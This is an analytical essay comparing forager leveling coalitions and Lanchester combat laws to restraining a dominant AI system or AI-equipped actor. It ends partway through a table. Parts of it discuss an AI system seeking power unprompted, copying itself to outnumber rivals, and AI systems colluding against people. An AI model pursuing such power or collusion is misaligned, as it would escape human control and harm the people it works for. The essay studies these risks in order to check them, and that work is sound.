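# Forager leveling coalitions as a model for checking power among AI systems and AI-equipped actors

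## How forager bands restrain would-be rulers

A leveling coalition is a group of weaker members who act together to stop a stronger one from dominating them. Anthropologists know these coalitions best from foragers, people who live mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering, and especially from those who move camp several times a year. In a number of these societies nobody can give an order that others must obey, and ordinary members work to keep it that way. They mock men who boast, ignore men who give orders, and on rare occasions kill someone who will not stop. If one AI system, or one company or government with AI systems at its command, grew much stronger than its rivals, could the rivals restrain it in a similar way by acting together? The forager record is useful for this question because it consists of real cases, including some failures.

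A band is a small camp of foragers whose membership shifts as people come and go. *Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) puts the groups of the Mbuti, who live in the Ituri rainforest of the Democratic Republic of Congo, at 20 to 100 people, and those of the Hadza of northern Tanzania at up to 100. Anthropologists now seldom use the word "band", but the paper keeps it because the older ethnographies use it. Dominance means coercive power, the ability to make others comply by force or the threat of it. Respect can give a fine hunter or a persuasive speaker plenty of influence in a band without dominance, because anyone may decline his advice. A would-be dominant is someone who tries to gain coercive power over the others.

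The best-known name for the forager arrangement is the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's term "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which the rank and file jointly dominate anyone who tries to rule. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, Boehm (1993) asked why people in many communities of a few dozen to a few hundred seem to live as political equals, when the African great apes have marked hierarchies and so do people in chiefdoms, kingdoms and states. He argued that these communities still have a hierarchy, but an inverted one. The biologist Ryan Earley, reviewing Boehm's later book on the subject for American Scientist (2000), wrote that Boehm chose the term so that readers would not mistake these societies for ones without competition or social order.

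### The sanctions, from laughter to killing

The mildest sanction is ridicule. The Canadian anthropologist Richard Lee was ridiculed in the 1960s, when he gave an ox for Christmas to a camp of !Kung, a San people of the Kalahari. They called the animal a bag of bones and joked that they would have to eat the horns. A man named Tomazo later explained that a young hunter who kills a lot of meat comes to think of himself as a chief and of everyone else as his servants. One day his pride will make him kill somebody, Tomazo said, so people run down his meat to make him gentle. Lee had not tried to rule anyone, but the !Kung treated conspicuous success as an early warning and acted before any offence.

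Thomson and colleagues, drawing on Colin Turnbull's fieldwork, report that the Mbuti exaggerate their ridicule more and more until the target laughs too, which keeps resentment low. If ridicule fails, people turn to gossip, songs about the offender and open criticism. Any Mbuti may stand in the middle of the camp and harangue everyone, and pointing at the culprit or naming him is especially humiliating. Among the Ju/'hoansi San, older women start public criticism more often than others do, which may make retaliation less likely. But when a man acts like a big shot, one critic is generally not enough, and it takes a coalition of several people to correct him.

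Followers also ignore an overbearing leader, deliberately do the opposite of what he asks, or replace him. They risk little by doing so, since he cannot enforce his orders. Among the Mbuti, a go-between called the *capita* carries messages to neighbouring farming villages, and outsiders sometimes mistake him for a chief. Occasionally a go-between tries to turn that standing into power inside the camp, and he then risks ridicule, replacement or ostracism.

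Shunning is harsher, because a forager depends on companions for food and protection as well as for company. The Mbuti may deny an antisocial person his share of the meat. San groups rarely need to order anyone out, because they can make an unrepentant offender feel so unwelcome, without open hostility, that he leaves on his own. People may also leave a domineering leader and join another camp, so that he has nobody to lead. Outright exile is uncommon, though all four of the groups that Thomson and colleagues studied have used it. In one Mbuti case, campmates blamed a person's witchcraft for a series of deaths and chose exile over any physical punishment. This case shows that a group can use the same sanctions to remove a scapegoat as it uses to remove a bully.

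Forager bands kill would-be rulers only as a last resort. P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* reproduces Boehm's collection of cases. The Iliaura of Australia wanted to be rid of a man whom the early ethnographers Spencer and Gillen described as "very quarrelsome and strong in magic", so they handed him over to a vengeance party of another people, the Arunta. The Yaruro of South America killed a "chief" for making his own deals with outsiders. Lee reported that a !Kung community may execute extremely aggressive men. Among the Hadza, one aggrieved person may act alone, since he can kill by stealth at little risk to himself.

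Boehm argues that a whole community can readily kill a dangerous man if the society does not feud and the man has no bodyguards or loyal police force. In societies where clans avenge their dead, killing an aggressor invites retaliation, although his own clan can put him to death without starting a feud. Killing, the last sanction, therefore depends on the would-be ruler being isolated. It would be much harder if he had a few dozen armed followers who obeyed him whatever he did.

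### Whether people level on purpose

Boehm was arguing against an older explanation of forager equality. In 1967, Morton Fried had linked it to "leveling mechanisms" that work without anyone intending them to. People who carry everything they own cannot pile up wealth. Game is scattered and unpredictable, so no one can monopolize it. Camps change membership so often that no one has time to establish authority. Over the following decades, anthropologists added mechanisms for other kinds of society, including the rise and fall of Melanesian "big men", the risks of keeping cattle, and gambling.

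Boehm thought these effects were real and potentially strong, but he denied that they amounted to a general theory. Egalitarian societies include settled gardeners and herders as well as nomads, and few of the proposed mechanisms apply to more than one type. He thought these societies shared small local groups and an ethos that disapproves of bossiness. He therefore surveyed ethnographies of bands and tribes, including cases from Africa, Australia, the Arctic, South America and New Guinea, for the specific things that followers do to leaders. He concluded that followers deliberately shape such societies, and that hierarchy seems absent because followers dominate their leaders. Lee had already given weight to the way !Kung followers hold ambitious men down, and James Woodburn had attributed the equality of three African forager societies to their members' intentions.

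Boehm counted only sanctions that people knowingly aimed at domination, so his survey depends on ethnographers' judgements of motive. The Gebusi of New Guinea, for example, killed "sorcerers" whose neighbours also considered them unusually aggressive, but Boehm excluded the case because the ethnographer Bruce Knauft did not believe that the Gebusi were consciously singling out aggressive men. Boehm also drew his interpretation from societies that were already egalitarian. The survey can therefore show how people hold would-be dominants down where they succeed, but not how often people elsewhere tried the same sanctions and failed.

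### Four African groups compared

Thomson and colleagues searched more systematically, using eHRAF World Cultures, a database of ethnographic texts whose staff index each paragraph by subject. Their first search, which was worldwide, used the codes for prestige and social stratification and returned 1,280 paragraphs on 73 forager cultures. The first 400 contained little about equality and rather more about hierarchy. They suspected that their search terms had biased the result, so they ran a second search on eleven broader codes, including community heads, social control and the accumulation of wealth. They limited this search to Africa, and it returned 666 paragraphs from 73 documents on four peoples unlikely to share recent common ancestry: the Hadza, the Mbuti, the San of southern Africa, and the Okiek of Kenya and northern Tanzania.

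One researcher then coded each paragraph for six mechanisms: moving camp, open access to resources and to the skills needed to use them, sharing, leadership without coercion, making decisions and settling disputes by talk and consensus, and enforcing norms against arrogance and stinginess. For each mechanism, the researcher marked whether the paragraph mentioned it, explicitly denied it or did not touch on it. Dropping the 123 paragraphs that touched on none of the six left 543. A second coder repeated the work on a tenth of the paragraphs and agreed 81.4% of the time.

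| Share of paragraphs mentioning | Mbuti | Hadza | San | Okiek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential mobility | 24% | 48% | 30% | 5% |
| Resource and role access | 29% | 21% | 41% | 26% |
| Sharing and transfer | 24% | 30% | 36% | 19% |
| Leadership | 28% | 58% | 53% | 72% |
| Decision making and disputes | 46% | 48% | 31% | 47% |
| Social norm reinforcement | 72% | 48% | 45% | 30% |
| Paragraphs kept | 160 | 33 | 307 | 43 |

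These percentages measure how much ethnographers wrote about each practice, not how common it was. The Okiek have the highest figure for leadership, yet Thomson and colleagues find them the least committed of the four peoples to keeping everyone level. The Okiek figure of 19% for sharing must come from trade, because the Okiek paragraphs describe trade and do not discuss sharing. The percentages also rest on few paragraphs. The mobility figure works out to 16 paragraphs for the Hadza and two for the Okiek. Thomson and colleagues caution that writers are more likely to report a leveling practice than its absence, that the ethnographers knew one another's theories, and that these four peoples are in the sample partly because they made the idea of egalitarian society famous. Most of the fieldwork dates from between 1950 and 1985.

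The descriptions behind the numbers are stronger evidence than the numbers themselves. The Hadza, Mbuti and San, who eat most of their food soon after getting it, use nearly all of the tactics for restraining would-be rulers. The Okiek use fewer. Okiek lineages inherit rights over tracts of forest and the honey in them, so people who depend on a particular tract cannot easily leave whoever controls it. Men also pass on hives and livestock, and councils of elders and circumcised men settle disputes.

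The three more mobile peoples also differ in how much they act together. The Mbuti and San decide by consensus and punish together, while the Hadza rely much more on individual independence. Woodburn said that the Hadza have no procedure for reaching joint decisions, although one of Thomson's co-authors has watched Hadza groups deliberate and thinks this an overstatement. The main restraints on a Hadza bully are that anyone can leave him and any man could kill him. Thomson and colleagues still find coalitions against hierarchical behaviour in all three groups, but the Hadza case suggests that a society can do much of its leveling without much coordination, provided that leaving is easy and the means of killing are widespread.

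Their wider comparisons give some support to both sides of the dispute between Boehm and the ecologists. The Datoga, who herd cattle, share territory, trade and marry with the Hadza, yet they have formal leaders, inherited wealth and large inequalities between households. Living near egalitarians was evidently not enough to spread the practice. When some !Kung settled down, centralized leadership and differences in wealth appeared among them. Both cases support the view that equality depends on circumstances. But the Tsimane of Bolivia, who garden as well as forage and move much less, still decide by consensus and penalize people who put themselves above others. Together, the cases suggest that the wish to avoid being ruled is common, and that circumstances largely determine whether people can act on it.

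### What "egalitarian" does not mean

No society that anthropologists call egalitarian is equal in every respect. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, document inequalities in seven domains: bodily capacities such as strength and skill, social connections, leadership, gender, age and knowledge, material wealth and land, and reproduction. The Hadza, for example, reserve the most prized cuts of large game for initiated men. Members of these societies also don't reliably prefer equal outcomes when they have a choice. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden propose defining an egalitarian society as one whose circumstances let most individuals secure their own access to resources, their own status and their own autonomy. Other definitions exist, and according to The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology's *Egalitarianism* (2022), the people anthropologists study also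 argue about what "equal" means.

The self-interested definition of leveling is the useful one for AI. On Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden's account, leveling requires only that most parties want to avoid subjection and have the means to resist it. If it required everyone to value fairness, the model would have little to offer in a world of competing companies, states and machines. But a coalition that succeeds in this sense can stop one member from ruling the rest and still leave plenty of inequality among them, and it need not protect anyone it leaves out.

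Researchers also disagree about how early humans lived. The Conversation's *The origins of human society are more complex than we thought* traces the picture of small, equal, wandering bands to a 1966 conference called Man the Hunter. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, challenge that picture with evidence from 34 world regions. They argue that recent foragers, many of whom live on marginal land and deal with farming neighbours, are a poor guide to the people of the last Ice Age, and that settled and stratified societies existed long before agriculture. David Wengrow and David Graeber, in *Farewell to the ‘childhood of man’*, discuss Ice Age finds that archaeologists often read as signs of rank. They propose that people of that period switched deliberately between hierarchical and egalitarian arrangements, perhaps with the seasons. If these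 critics are right, Boehm's evolutionary story, in which long ages of leveling helped to shape human morality, loses much of its support. The evidence for leveling itself remains, because twentieth-century observers described people holding would-be dominants down, and their accounts are instructive even if leveling was not the normal human condition. A more varied past even helps, because societies where leveling failed or never started show which circumstances it needs. Deliberate switching would also fit Boehm's view that people level on purpose.

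### The conditions, and the powerful parties in the AI case

Neither Boehm nor Thomson and colleagues apply any of this to AI, and Thomson and colleagues warn that what works in a small forager group may not work in a far more complex society. Applying the model to AI is therefore an inference, and it should be tested against each of the six conditions that forager leveling seems to depend on. The first is rough parity of force, meaning that no party can defeat the others combined and each can seriously harm any other. The members must also know who is gaining power and be able to act together on that knowledge. Leaving must be easy, and the would-be ruler must need the others' cooperation. Finally, there must be little storable wealth, meaning goods that someone can accumulate, keep from others and later turn into power.

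Two kinds of powerful party could play the bully's role. One is an AI system acting on its own, which seeks power without being told to. Dan Hendrycks proposes countering such systems with an "AI Leviathan", a league of cooperating AI systems. The other is an AI-equipped actor: a person, firm or state whose power comes largely from AI systems that obey it. The forager conditions may hold for one kind and not the other. For instance, an AI-equipped actor may have something close to the loyal police force whose absence Boehm thought so important, while an AI system acting alone may still need people to run the power plants.

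AI systems and AI-equipped actors both depend on compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Compute is scarce, expensive and easy to keep from others, which makes it the obvious candidate for storable wealth. Open-weight models are harder to keep from others because their trained parameters are published, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. They are the closest AI counterpart to the tools that every !Kung man could make for himself from freely available materials, although the hardware needed to run them is not freely available.

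## How many weak members it takes to outweigh a strong one

Parity of force requires that no party can defeat the others combined, and the others' combined strength depends on how they fight. Ten weak fighters who can all strike at once threaten a strong one far more than ten who must face him one at a time. Frederick Lanchester described this difference with equations in 1916, with modern armies in mind, and biologists have since applied them to ants, lions and chimpanzees.

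### The linear law and the square law

Suppose that m fighters of ability p meet n fighters of ability q, where ability means the rate at which one fighter puts opponents out of action. Johnson and MacKay (2015), in *Fight the power*, start with a fight that consists of duels. Each fighter engages one opponent, and spare members of the larger side wait their turn. If d duels are under way, the first side loses members at the rate q × d and the other side at the rate p × d. The ratio of their losses is therefore always q to p, however many duels are going on. Adding up the losses until one side has nobody left shows that the first side wins if

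p × m > q × n

This is the linear law: a side's strength is its members' ability times their number.

Now let everyone strike at once. The first side loses members at the rate q × n, because all n opponents are attacking it, and the other side loses them at the rate p × m. Dividing one rate by the other gives dm/dn = qn/pm, or pm dm = qn dn, and integrating both sides shows that pm² − qn² keeps the same value throughout the fight. If that value is positive at the start, the first side can never be the one that reaches zero. It wins if

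p × m² > q × n²

This is the square law. Numbers count twice, because the larger side lands more blows and each of its members receives fewer.

Johnson and MacKay give an example in which one side's fighters are 30% better and the other side has 20% more of them. The better fighters win under the linear law, since 1.3 exceeds 1.2, but the larger side wins under the square law, since 1.2 squared is 1.44, which exceeds 1.3. Under the square law, a side also does worse if its fighters arrive in separate groups. If 100 fighters face 100 equally good opponents who arrive in two batches of 50, they beat both batches and 71 of them survive, whereas under the linear law everyone on both sides dies.

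The laws also imply different risks for each member. In a fight to the finish between equally able fighters, a member of a side that outnumbers its opponents three to one has a one in three chance of dying under the linear law and about a one in 18 chance under the square law. Joining a coalition is much less dangerous when everyone can strike together, which weakens the temptation to leave the fighting to others.

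Weapons and terrain help determine which law applies. Johnson and MacKay estimate that only three or four unarmed attackers can reach one victim at once, so a tenth attacker adds nothing. Projectiles remove that limit. Among the Mae Enga of New Guinea, an agile man can dodge one arrow but not many at once. A narrow approach restores the limit. In 1867, about a thousand Sioux attacked a small US Army post up a ravine, where the warriors in front blocked the fire of those behind, and the post held.

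### Ten against one

Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008) use the square law in their model in *Dynamics of alliance formation and the egalitarian revolution*. They wanted to know whether unequal, self-interested rivals could become a group of equals. They define a coalition's strength S as the average ability of its members times the square of their number. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, shows that the average is the right figure to use for a side whose members differ in ability. To allow for luck, Gavrilets and colleagues give a coalition of strength S1 a probability of S1/(S1 + S2) of beating one of strength S2.

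Under the square law, ten members of ability 1 have a combined strength of 1 × 10² = 100, while a lone rival of ability 10 has a strength of 10 × 1² = 10. The ten therefore win with probability 100/110, or 91%. Under the linear law, each side has a strength of 10 and a 50% chance of winning. The rival would need an ability of 100 to get even odds under the square law. Four members are enough to make the group more likely than not to beat the rival of ability 10 under the square law (16 against 10, or 62%), whereas the linear law requires all ten for even odds.

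These figures assume that the rival is more dangerous than other fighters but no harder to hurt. That suits riflemen, whose weapons don't protect them from bullets. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003), in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, object that it doesn't suit animals, whose size and skill help them both attack and defend themselves. Their general version of the laws raises ability to one exponent and number to another, and the side with the larger product wins. If ability protects a fighter as much as it helps him harm his opponents, its exponent is 2 instead of 1. Applying their condition to the same contest gives very different thresholds.

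| Rule | Members of ability 1 who match a lone rival of ability 10 | Ability at which a lone rival matches ten members |
|---|---|---|
| Square law | 3.2 | 100 |
| Square law, and ability also protects | 10 | 10 |
| Linear law | 10 | 10 |
| Linear law, and ability also protects | 100 | 3.2 |

So the coalition's large margin under the square law depends on the rival being easy to hurt. An AI system that was good at breaking into other systems and equally good at keeping intruders out would belong in one of the rows where ability also protects its holder.

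Real battles seldom follow the square law. Johnson and MacKay report that early evidence supported it, but later studies found land and air battles closer to the linear law, partly because an outnumbered force tries to stop its opponents from ganging up. MacKay cites an analysis of many battles in which the best fit implies that strength grows with numbers raised to the power of about 0.7. With that exponent, it would take ten members to match a rival of ability 5, although MacKay thinks such fitted models do little to help predict a particular battle.

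Small surprise attacks fit the square law better, because a lone victim has no one to guard his back. Wilson, Britton and Franks (2002), in *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle*, found that a square-law model predicted when wild chimpanzees were willing to approach the recorded calls of strangers. The model also implies that chimpanzees should join a fight with several on each side only if they outnumber their opponents by 1.5 to one. This is evidence about when chimpanzees choose to fight, not about who gets hurt. Still, when a forager band kills a bully, the killing is much more like a raid than a battle, because several armed people attack one man who may not see them coming.

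A very powerful AI system may be closer to a case MacKay treats separately, in which a few vastly more effective fighters face a crowd. The strong side finds targets everywhere, while most of the crowd cannot use its weapons against them. MacKay shows that at least the early stages of such a fight can follow the linear law even when everyone is free to aim at anyone. Contests over AI may not involve weapons at all, and then how the members' strength adds up depends on what the parties do to each other. Ten suppliers who cut off a company on the same day may hurt it more than ten who do so in turn, because it cannot switch from one to the next. But ten rivals who have all found the same flaw in the company's software can do little more than one could.

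### A rival that can copy itself

Unlike a forager bully, who is one man, an AI system could become many by copying its own code, as Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Gavrilets and colleagues were modelling apes and early humans and did not consider such a rival, so applying their formula to one goes beyond their results.

Suppose the rival has ability 4 and faces the same ten members of ability 1. Alone, it has a strength of 4 against their 100 and wins about 4% of the time. Five copies have a strength of 4 × 5² = 100, which equals that of the ten members. Ten copies have a strength of 400 and win 80% of the time. In general, matching n members of ability 1 takes n divided by the square root of s copies of ability s.

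Copies need compute, so a fairer test may be to hold the rival's total ability fixed and let it choose how many copies to split into. With a total ability of 10, k copies have an ability of 10/k each, and their strength under the square law is (10/k) × k², or 10k. As a single system, the rival wins 9% of the time against the ten. As ten copies of ability 1, it has even odds, and as twenty copies of ability 0.5, it wins 67% of the time. Under the linear law, splitting gives it no advantage. The square law protects a band from a bully because the band has more members, so it would equally favor a rival that copied itself until it outnumbered everyone else.

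These figures may overstate the rival's strength. Copies of one system share its flaws, so an attack that disables one may disable all of them, which would make their effective number smaller. The other members may also be able to copy themselves, in which case the outcome depends on who has more hardware. However, copies with the same aims may need less persuading to act together than ten separate parties do.

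Hendrycks offers a simpler test for his AI Leviathan, which he models on Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy. He writes that the Leviathan works "as long as one agent is not stronger than the rest combined" and would be useless otherwise. This worries him because power often has a long-tailed distribution, with most of it at the very top. He also warns that AI systems able to cooperate against a power-seeker could collude against people.

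If "combined" means that the members' abilities add up, this criterion is the linear law, and ten members of ability 1 can hold a rival of ability up to 10. Under the square law, the criterion is too strict for a rival that remains a single system, because the ten would be stronger until its ability reached 100. It is too lenient for a rival that outnumbers them. Twenty copies of ability 0.4 have a total ability of only 8, so by Hendrycks's criterion the ten could hold them. But under the square law the copies have a strength of 0.4 × 20² = 160, compared with 100 for the ten, and they win 62% of the time. A regulator who used the criterion would need to know both how many systems a rival could field at once and how capable its best one was.

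### How an alliance forms

These calculations all assume that every member joins in. If only five of the ten members join in against the rival of ability 10, their chance of winning falls from 91% to 71% under the square law, and from 50% to 33% under the linear law. Most of the model by Gavrilets and colleagues concerns who joins in and why.

The simulated group usually has 20 members, each with a fighting ability drawn at random between 0 and 10. Every member repeatedly gets into conflicts with others picked at random. Each bystander learns of a given conflict with a fixed probability, called awareness, which is 0.5 by default. A bystander who knows of the conflict considers one of the two opponents, picked at random, and either helps him or moves on to consider the other.

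Whether he helps depends on his affinity for that person, a number that can be positive or negative. The chance of helping is 5% at zero affinity and rises along an S-shaped curve, reaching about 50% at an affinity of 6 and 89% at 10 with the default settings. Once everyone has picked a side, the square law sets the odds of winning. After the conflict, members of the winning side add 1 to their affinity for each other, members of the losing side add 0.5, and opponents subtract 0.5. All affinities also fade towards zero at a rate of 0.05 per unit of time, so an old affinity halves in about 14 units, during which each member starts about 14 conflicts.

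Alliances form suddenly in this model, even though nobody in it plans a coalition, values equality or works out who will win. When Gavrilets and colleagues increase the group's size, its awareness or its members' readiness to step in, or slow the fading of affinities, the group jumps from having no alliances to having at least one in which the members always support each other. For anyone who hopes to build a coalition, this sharp threshold means that a modest gain or loss in information or memory could determine whether a strong alliance forms.

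Members of an alliance do about equally well whatever their fighting ability, but members of different alliances can fare very differently, so inequality in the group as a whole need not fall. To get a single alliance, Gavrilets and colleagues add generations to the model. Newcomers replace members who die and inherit the friendships and enmities of a parent or role model. Several alliances persist if newcomers inherit little. If they inherit nearly everything, large alliances win more, attract more successors and grow until one includes the whole group. This can take only a few generations, and strong and weak members then have similar success. The group-wide alliance is the model's version of a reverse dominance hierarchy.

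### Why it can fall apart

Gavrilets and colleagues found that, with the default settings and complete inheritance of affinities, an alliance of the whole group soon broke up through internal conflicts because its members had only each other to fight. One alliance then slowly took over again, and the cycle repeated. The dominant alliance held together fairly well as long as at least one person remained outside it. In their approximation for a group of 20, the average affinity inside the alliance settles at 15 if it includes everyone and at 23.75 if it excludes one person, because shared victories over the outsider strengthen the members' bonds. This is a problem for anyone who wants a coalition to protect all parties, since the model's alliances are more stable when they have an outsider to fight.

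Gavrilets and colleagues also propose a condition for lasting equality. Affinities vary around their average, and they conjecture that the alliance is safe if that average is more than about three standard deviations above zero, so that hardly any pair slips into enmity. This works out roughly as

2αNω²/μ > 10 × (var δ/δ̄² + 1 − ω²)

Here α is the rate at which each member starts conflicts (1 by default), N is the size of the group, ω is awareness, and μ is the rate at which affinities fade. δ̄ and var δ are the mean and variance of the four changes in affinity, which are 1 between winners, 0.5 between losers, and −0.5 in each direction between opponents. Awareness is squared because two bystanders' feelings about each other change only if both knew of the conflict.

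With the default values, the left side is 2 × 20 × 0.25/0.05 = 200. The four changes have a mean of 0.125 and a population variance of about 0.42, so var δ/δ̄² is 27 and the right side is 10 × 27.75 = 277.5. Since 200 is smaller, equality should be unstable. Halving the rate of fading to 0.025 doubles the left side to 400, and equality should last. In the simulations, as predicted, the group with the default rate went through cycles of collapse, and the group with the halved rate settled into equality.

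Raising awareness from 0.5 to 0.6 should also be enough, but only just, because the left side of the condition becomes 288 and the right side 276.4. Enlarging the group from 20 to 28 should be enough too, provided that awareness stays at 0.5, which is hard to ensure as groups grow. Gavrilets and colleagues report no simulations of group-wide equality at these settings. The condition is itself a rough conjecture, so the thin margin in the first case means little.

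The condition also depends on how people treat each other after a defeat. If losing together left affinities unchanged instead of adding 0.5, the mean of the four changes would be zero, and no amount of awareness or memory could make equality stable. If losing together bound people as strongly as winning together, the right side of the condition would drop to 97.5, and the default group would meet it easily. Equality is therefore much harder to sustain when coalition members blame each other for a failed attempt to restrain someone than when they stay loyal.

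Gavrilets and colleagues speculate that equality ended when the first states arose because technology and culture made the size of a coalition matter much less than one person's ability to control and use resources such as weapons, information and food. In the model's terms, this would mean that members' abilities became far more unequal and the square law stopped applying. Without the square law, the lone rival of ability 10 would go from a 9% chance against ten members to even odds, even if abilities stayed the same. They did not simulate this transition, so their explanation remains a guess, but an AI-equipped actor who controls decisive resources through obedient machines would fit it.

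The model's bystanders don't weigh the costs, benefits or risks of joining in, and they have no cultural beliefs about whom to support. The paper therefore advises care in applying the model to contemporary people, including hunter-gatherers. The model also leaves out strategy, so a strong member cannot buy off a rival's friends or wait until they are distracted, as companies, states and AI systems would surely try to do. Members also cannot leave the group, although leaving is one of the main ways foragers escape a bully.

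The range of abilities is also narrow. In a group of 20 with abilities drawn evenly between 0 and 10, the strongest member is typically about twice as able as the average, and two average members together would beat him about two times in three. The simulations therefore show that a group can handle differences of that size, but they don't test how it would fare against a rival ten or a hundred times stronger than everyone else.

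### When leveling pays

Pandit and van Schaik (2003), in *A model for leveling coalitions among primate males*, include the self-interest that the 2008 model leaves out. They rank the males in a group by how many offspring they can expect to father, and assume that each male's share is smaller than that of the male above him by a fixed fraction, b. When b is close to 1, the top male gets nearly everything, and when it is close to 0, all do about equally well. They take a coalition's strength to be the sum of its members' shares, on the theory that animals fight as hard as the prize is worth to them. A leveling coalition must be stronger than the top male, and each member must gain from the flatter distribution it brings about.

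If b is 0.5 or more, no coalition can pass the test of strength. If the top male's share is 1 and b is 0.5, the others have 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which never add up to 1 however many of them there are. This is Hendrycks's criterion again: in a steep enough hierarchy, the top member is stronger than all the rest combined.

The test of self-interest rules out more coalitions. In a group of eleven males with b at 0.3, the shares run 1, 0.7, 0.49, 0.34 and so on. The males ranked second and third already do better than they would in a flatter group, so they have no reason to join, but the fourth and everyone below him can gain. The males ranked fourth to ninth have a combined share of 1.01, just enough to outweigh the top male. This matches the pattern Pandit and van Schaik found for groups of eleven, in which members come mainly from the middle and lower ranks and the most common size for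 a workable coalition is six.

Organizing a coalition also reduces what each member gains. Pandit and van Schaik assume this loss grows with the number of pairs in the coalition, since every pair has to coordinate. Six members make 15 pairs, so at their illustrative value of 0.004 per pair, each member loses 0.06, compared with an average male's whole share of about 0.09. With this loss included, workable coalitions are smaller and form further down the ranks.

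The evidence from baboons is mixed. Consistent with the model, males form leveling coalitions in East Africa but not in southern Africa, where the top male tends to monopolize the females. The model also correctly predicts that most coalition members hold middle or low ranks. But real baboon coalitions average between two and three males, and without coordination costs the model predicts much larger ones. Adding those costs makes the predicted coalitions smaller, but their members' ranks no longer match the observed ones.

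Pandit and van Schaik argue that human foragers resemble the version without costs, because language makes coordination easy and pair bonds keep b low. They conclude that large human coalitions may not require the hunting weapons, political intelligence or moral communities that Boehm thought essential. But they did not test this on forager data, and their model assumes that fighting ability matters only through rank, so it cannot show how much weapons contributed.

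Pandit and van Schaik's reasoning suggests a weak point in any leveling coalition among AI companies or states. In their group of eleven, whenever b is low enough for leveling to be possible, the second-ranking male loses by it. If the gains from AI were distributed the same way, the runner-up might prefer to keep its place, even though its strength is what a coalition would most want to add. A runner-up that feared outright subjection by the leader would calculate differently, but the model leaves out that fear because its top male takes a larger share without ever gaining the power to give orders.

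## Rough parity of force and the gap between AI systems

The animals in Pandit and van Schaik's model fight with their bodies, so a large male is both hard to beat and hard to hurt. Foragers, however, have weapons. James Woodburn pointed out in *Egalitarian Societies* (1982) that the bows and arrows the Hadza hunt with kill people as readily as game. A Hadza man who bullies others could be shot by someone hidden in the bush or while he sleeps in camp, and he has no good defence against either.

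### How weapons made the strong vulnerable

Hadza men differ in fighting skill, but one good shot can kill even the best archer in a camp, and he can't keep constant watch alone. His skill therefore makes him more dangerous without making him much safer. Every man can also easily make his own weapons, so no one can disarm the rest by controlling the supply.

Weapons may explain why mobile foragers lack hierarchy. Hawkes argues in *Hunting and the Evolution of Egalitarian Societies* that their inability to accumulate wealth is not enough to explain it, since all the great apes have male dominance hierarchies.

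In *Zoon politikon* (2015), Herbert Gintis, Carel van Schaik and Christopher Boehm argue that the usual primate hierarchy was undermined once group members needed each other to hunt and carried weapons that could kill a person. Early humans walked upright and raised their young cooperatively, and changes in their environment made the meat of large animals worth pursuing. Fire and cooking made it more valuable. Coordinated hunting and scavenging therefore brought large benefits, and people increasingly hunted with wooden spears and stone points. In a 2019 restatement, Gintis and colleagues add that the advantage went to individuals who could communicate and persuade in moral terms.

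Coalitions alone might not have been enough to end dominance. Chimpanzees also form coalitions, and one that overthrows a top male can put another in his place. The top position is much less attractive if even the weakest member has a weapon that can kill whoever holds it. This explanation is a hypothesis about a transition that nobody observed, and evidence from living foragers can show only that weapons restrain bullies now.

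In *The Effects of Extra-Somatic Weapons on the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Phillips, Li and Kendall (2014) simulated the evolution of 25 strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with and without weapons. In this game, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting scores higher in any single round, but two players who keep cooperating do better than two who keep defecting. Cooperative strategies did better with weapons than without them, and uncooperative ones did worse. The reasoning is that defectors get into more disputes, and weapons make disputes deadly. But the model assumes that weapons equalize power, so it can't be evidence that they do. It also covers only cheating between pairs of players, not attempts to rule a group.

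Parity does not bring peace either. Fieldwork recorded 81 disputes among the Ju/'hoansi in the 1960s. Of these, 37 involved weapons, and some violence ended in death. No one had the authority to separate the parties.

Later military technology often favoured the few. Armour stops arrows, and a horse lets its rider choose when to fight and when to leave, but both cost far more than a bow. Standing forces made an even bigger difference, because guards can take turns sleeping, which removes a Hadza killer's chance to attack a sleeping victim. A ruler with armour, horses and guards was once again both dangerous and hard to hurt. Firearms later reversed part of this change by reducing the armoured horseman's advantage. Parity depends on which weapons exist, who can afford them and whether anyone has a defence against them.

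### How far apart the leading developers are

These anthropologists do not discuss AI, but their argument about weapons suggests that the gap between the strongest AI developer and the others matters less than whether the others can hurt that developer, though the gap is much easier to measure.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reported Epoch's figures in mid-2026, the top model had changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

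That count is weaker evidence of parity than it looks because it covers models, not companies. Epoch AI's list of record-holding reasoning models starts with o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. OpenAI made three of these four, and its o1 took the record from its own o1-mini. Some of the margins are also within the uncertainty of the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 and o1 scored 142.7, with overlapping 90% intervals.

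Still, no company has a clear lead over its nearest rivals. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to first place than any Google model had been since February.

The gap between countries is wider. Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the current lag at about six and a half months, which is short given that the article also estimates the US has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power.

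People outside the leading companies can run open-weight models without anyone's permission. To measure how far these models trail closed ones, researchers usually take an open model's score and find the date when a closed model first reached it. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson did this for Epoch AI in May 2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) repeated the exercise in December with a different index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the institute's own hacking tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index that measures cyber skills.

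| Measured by | What trails | On what | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
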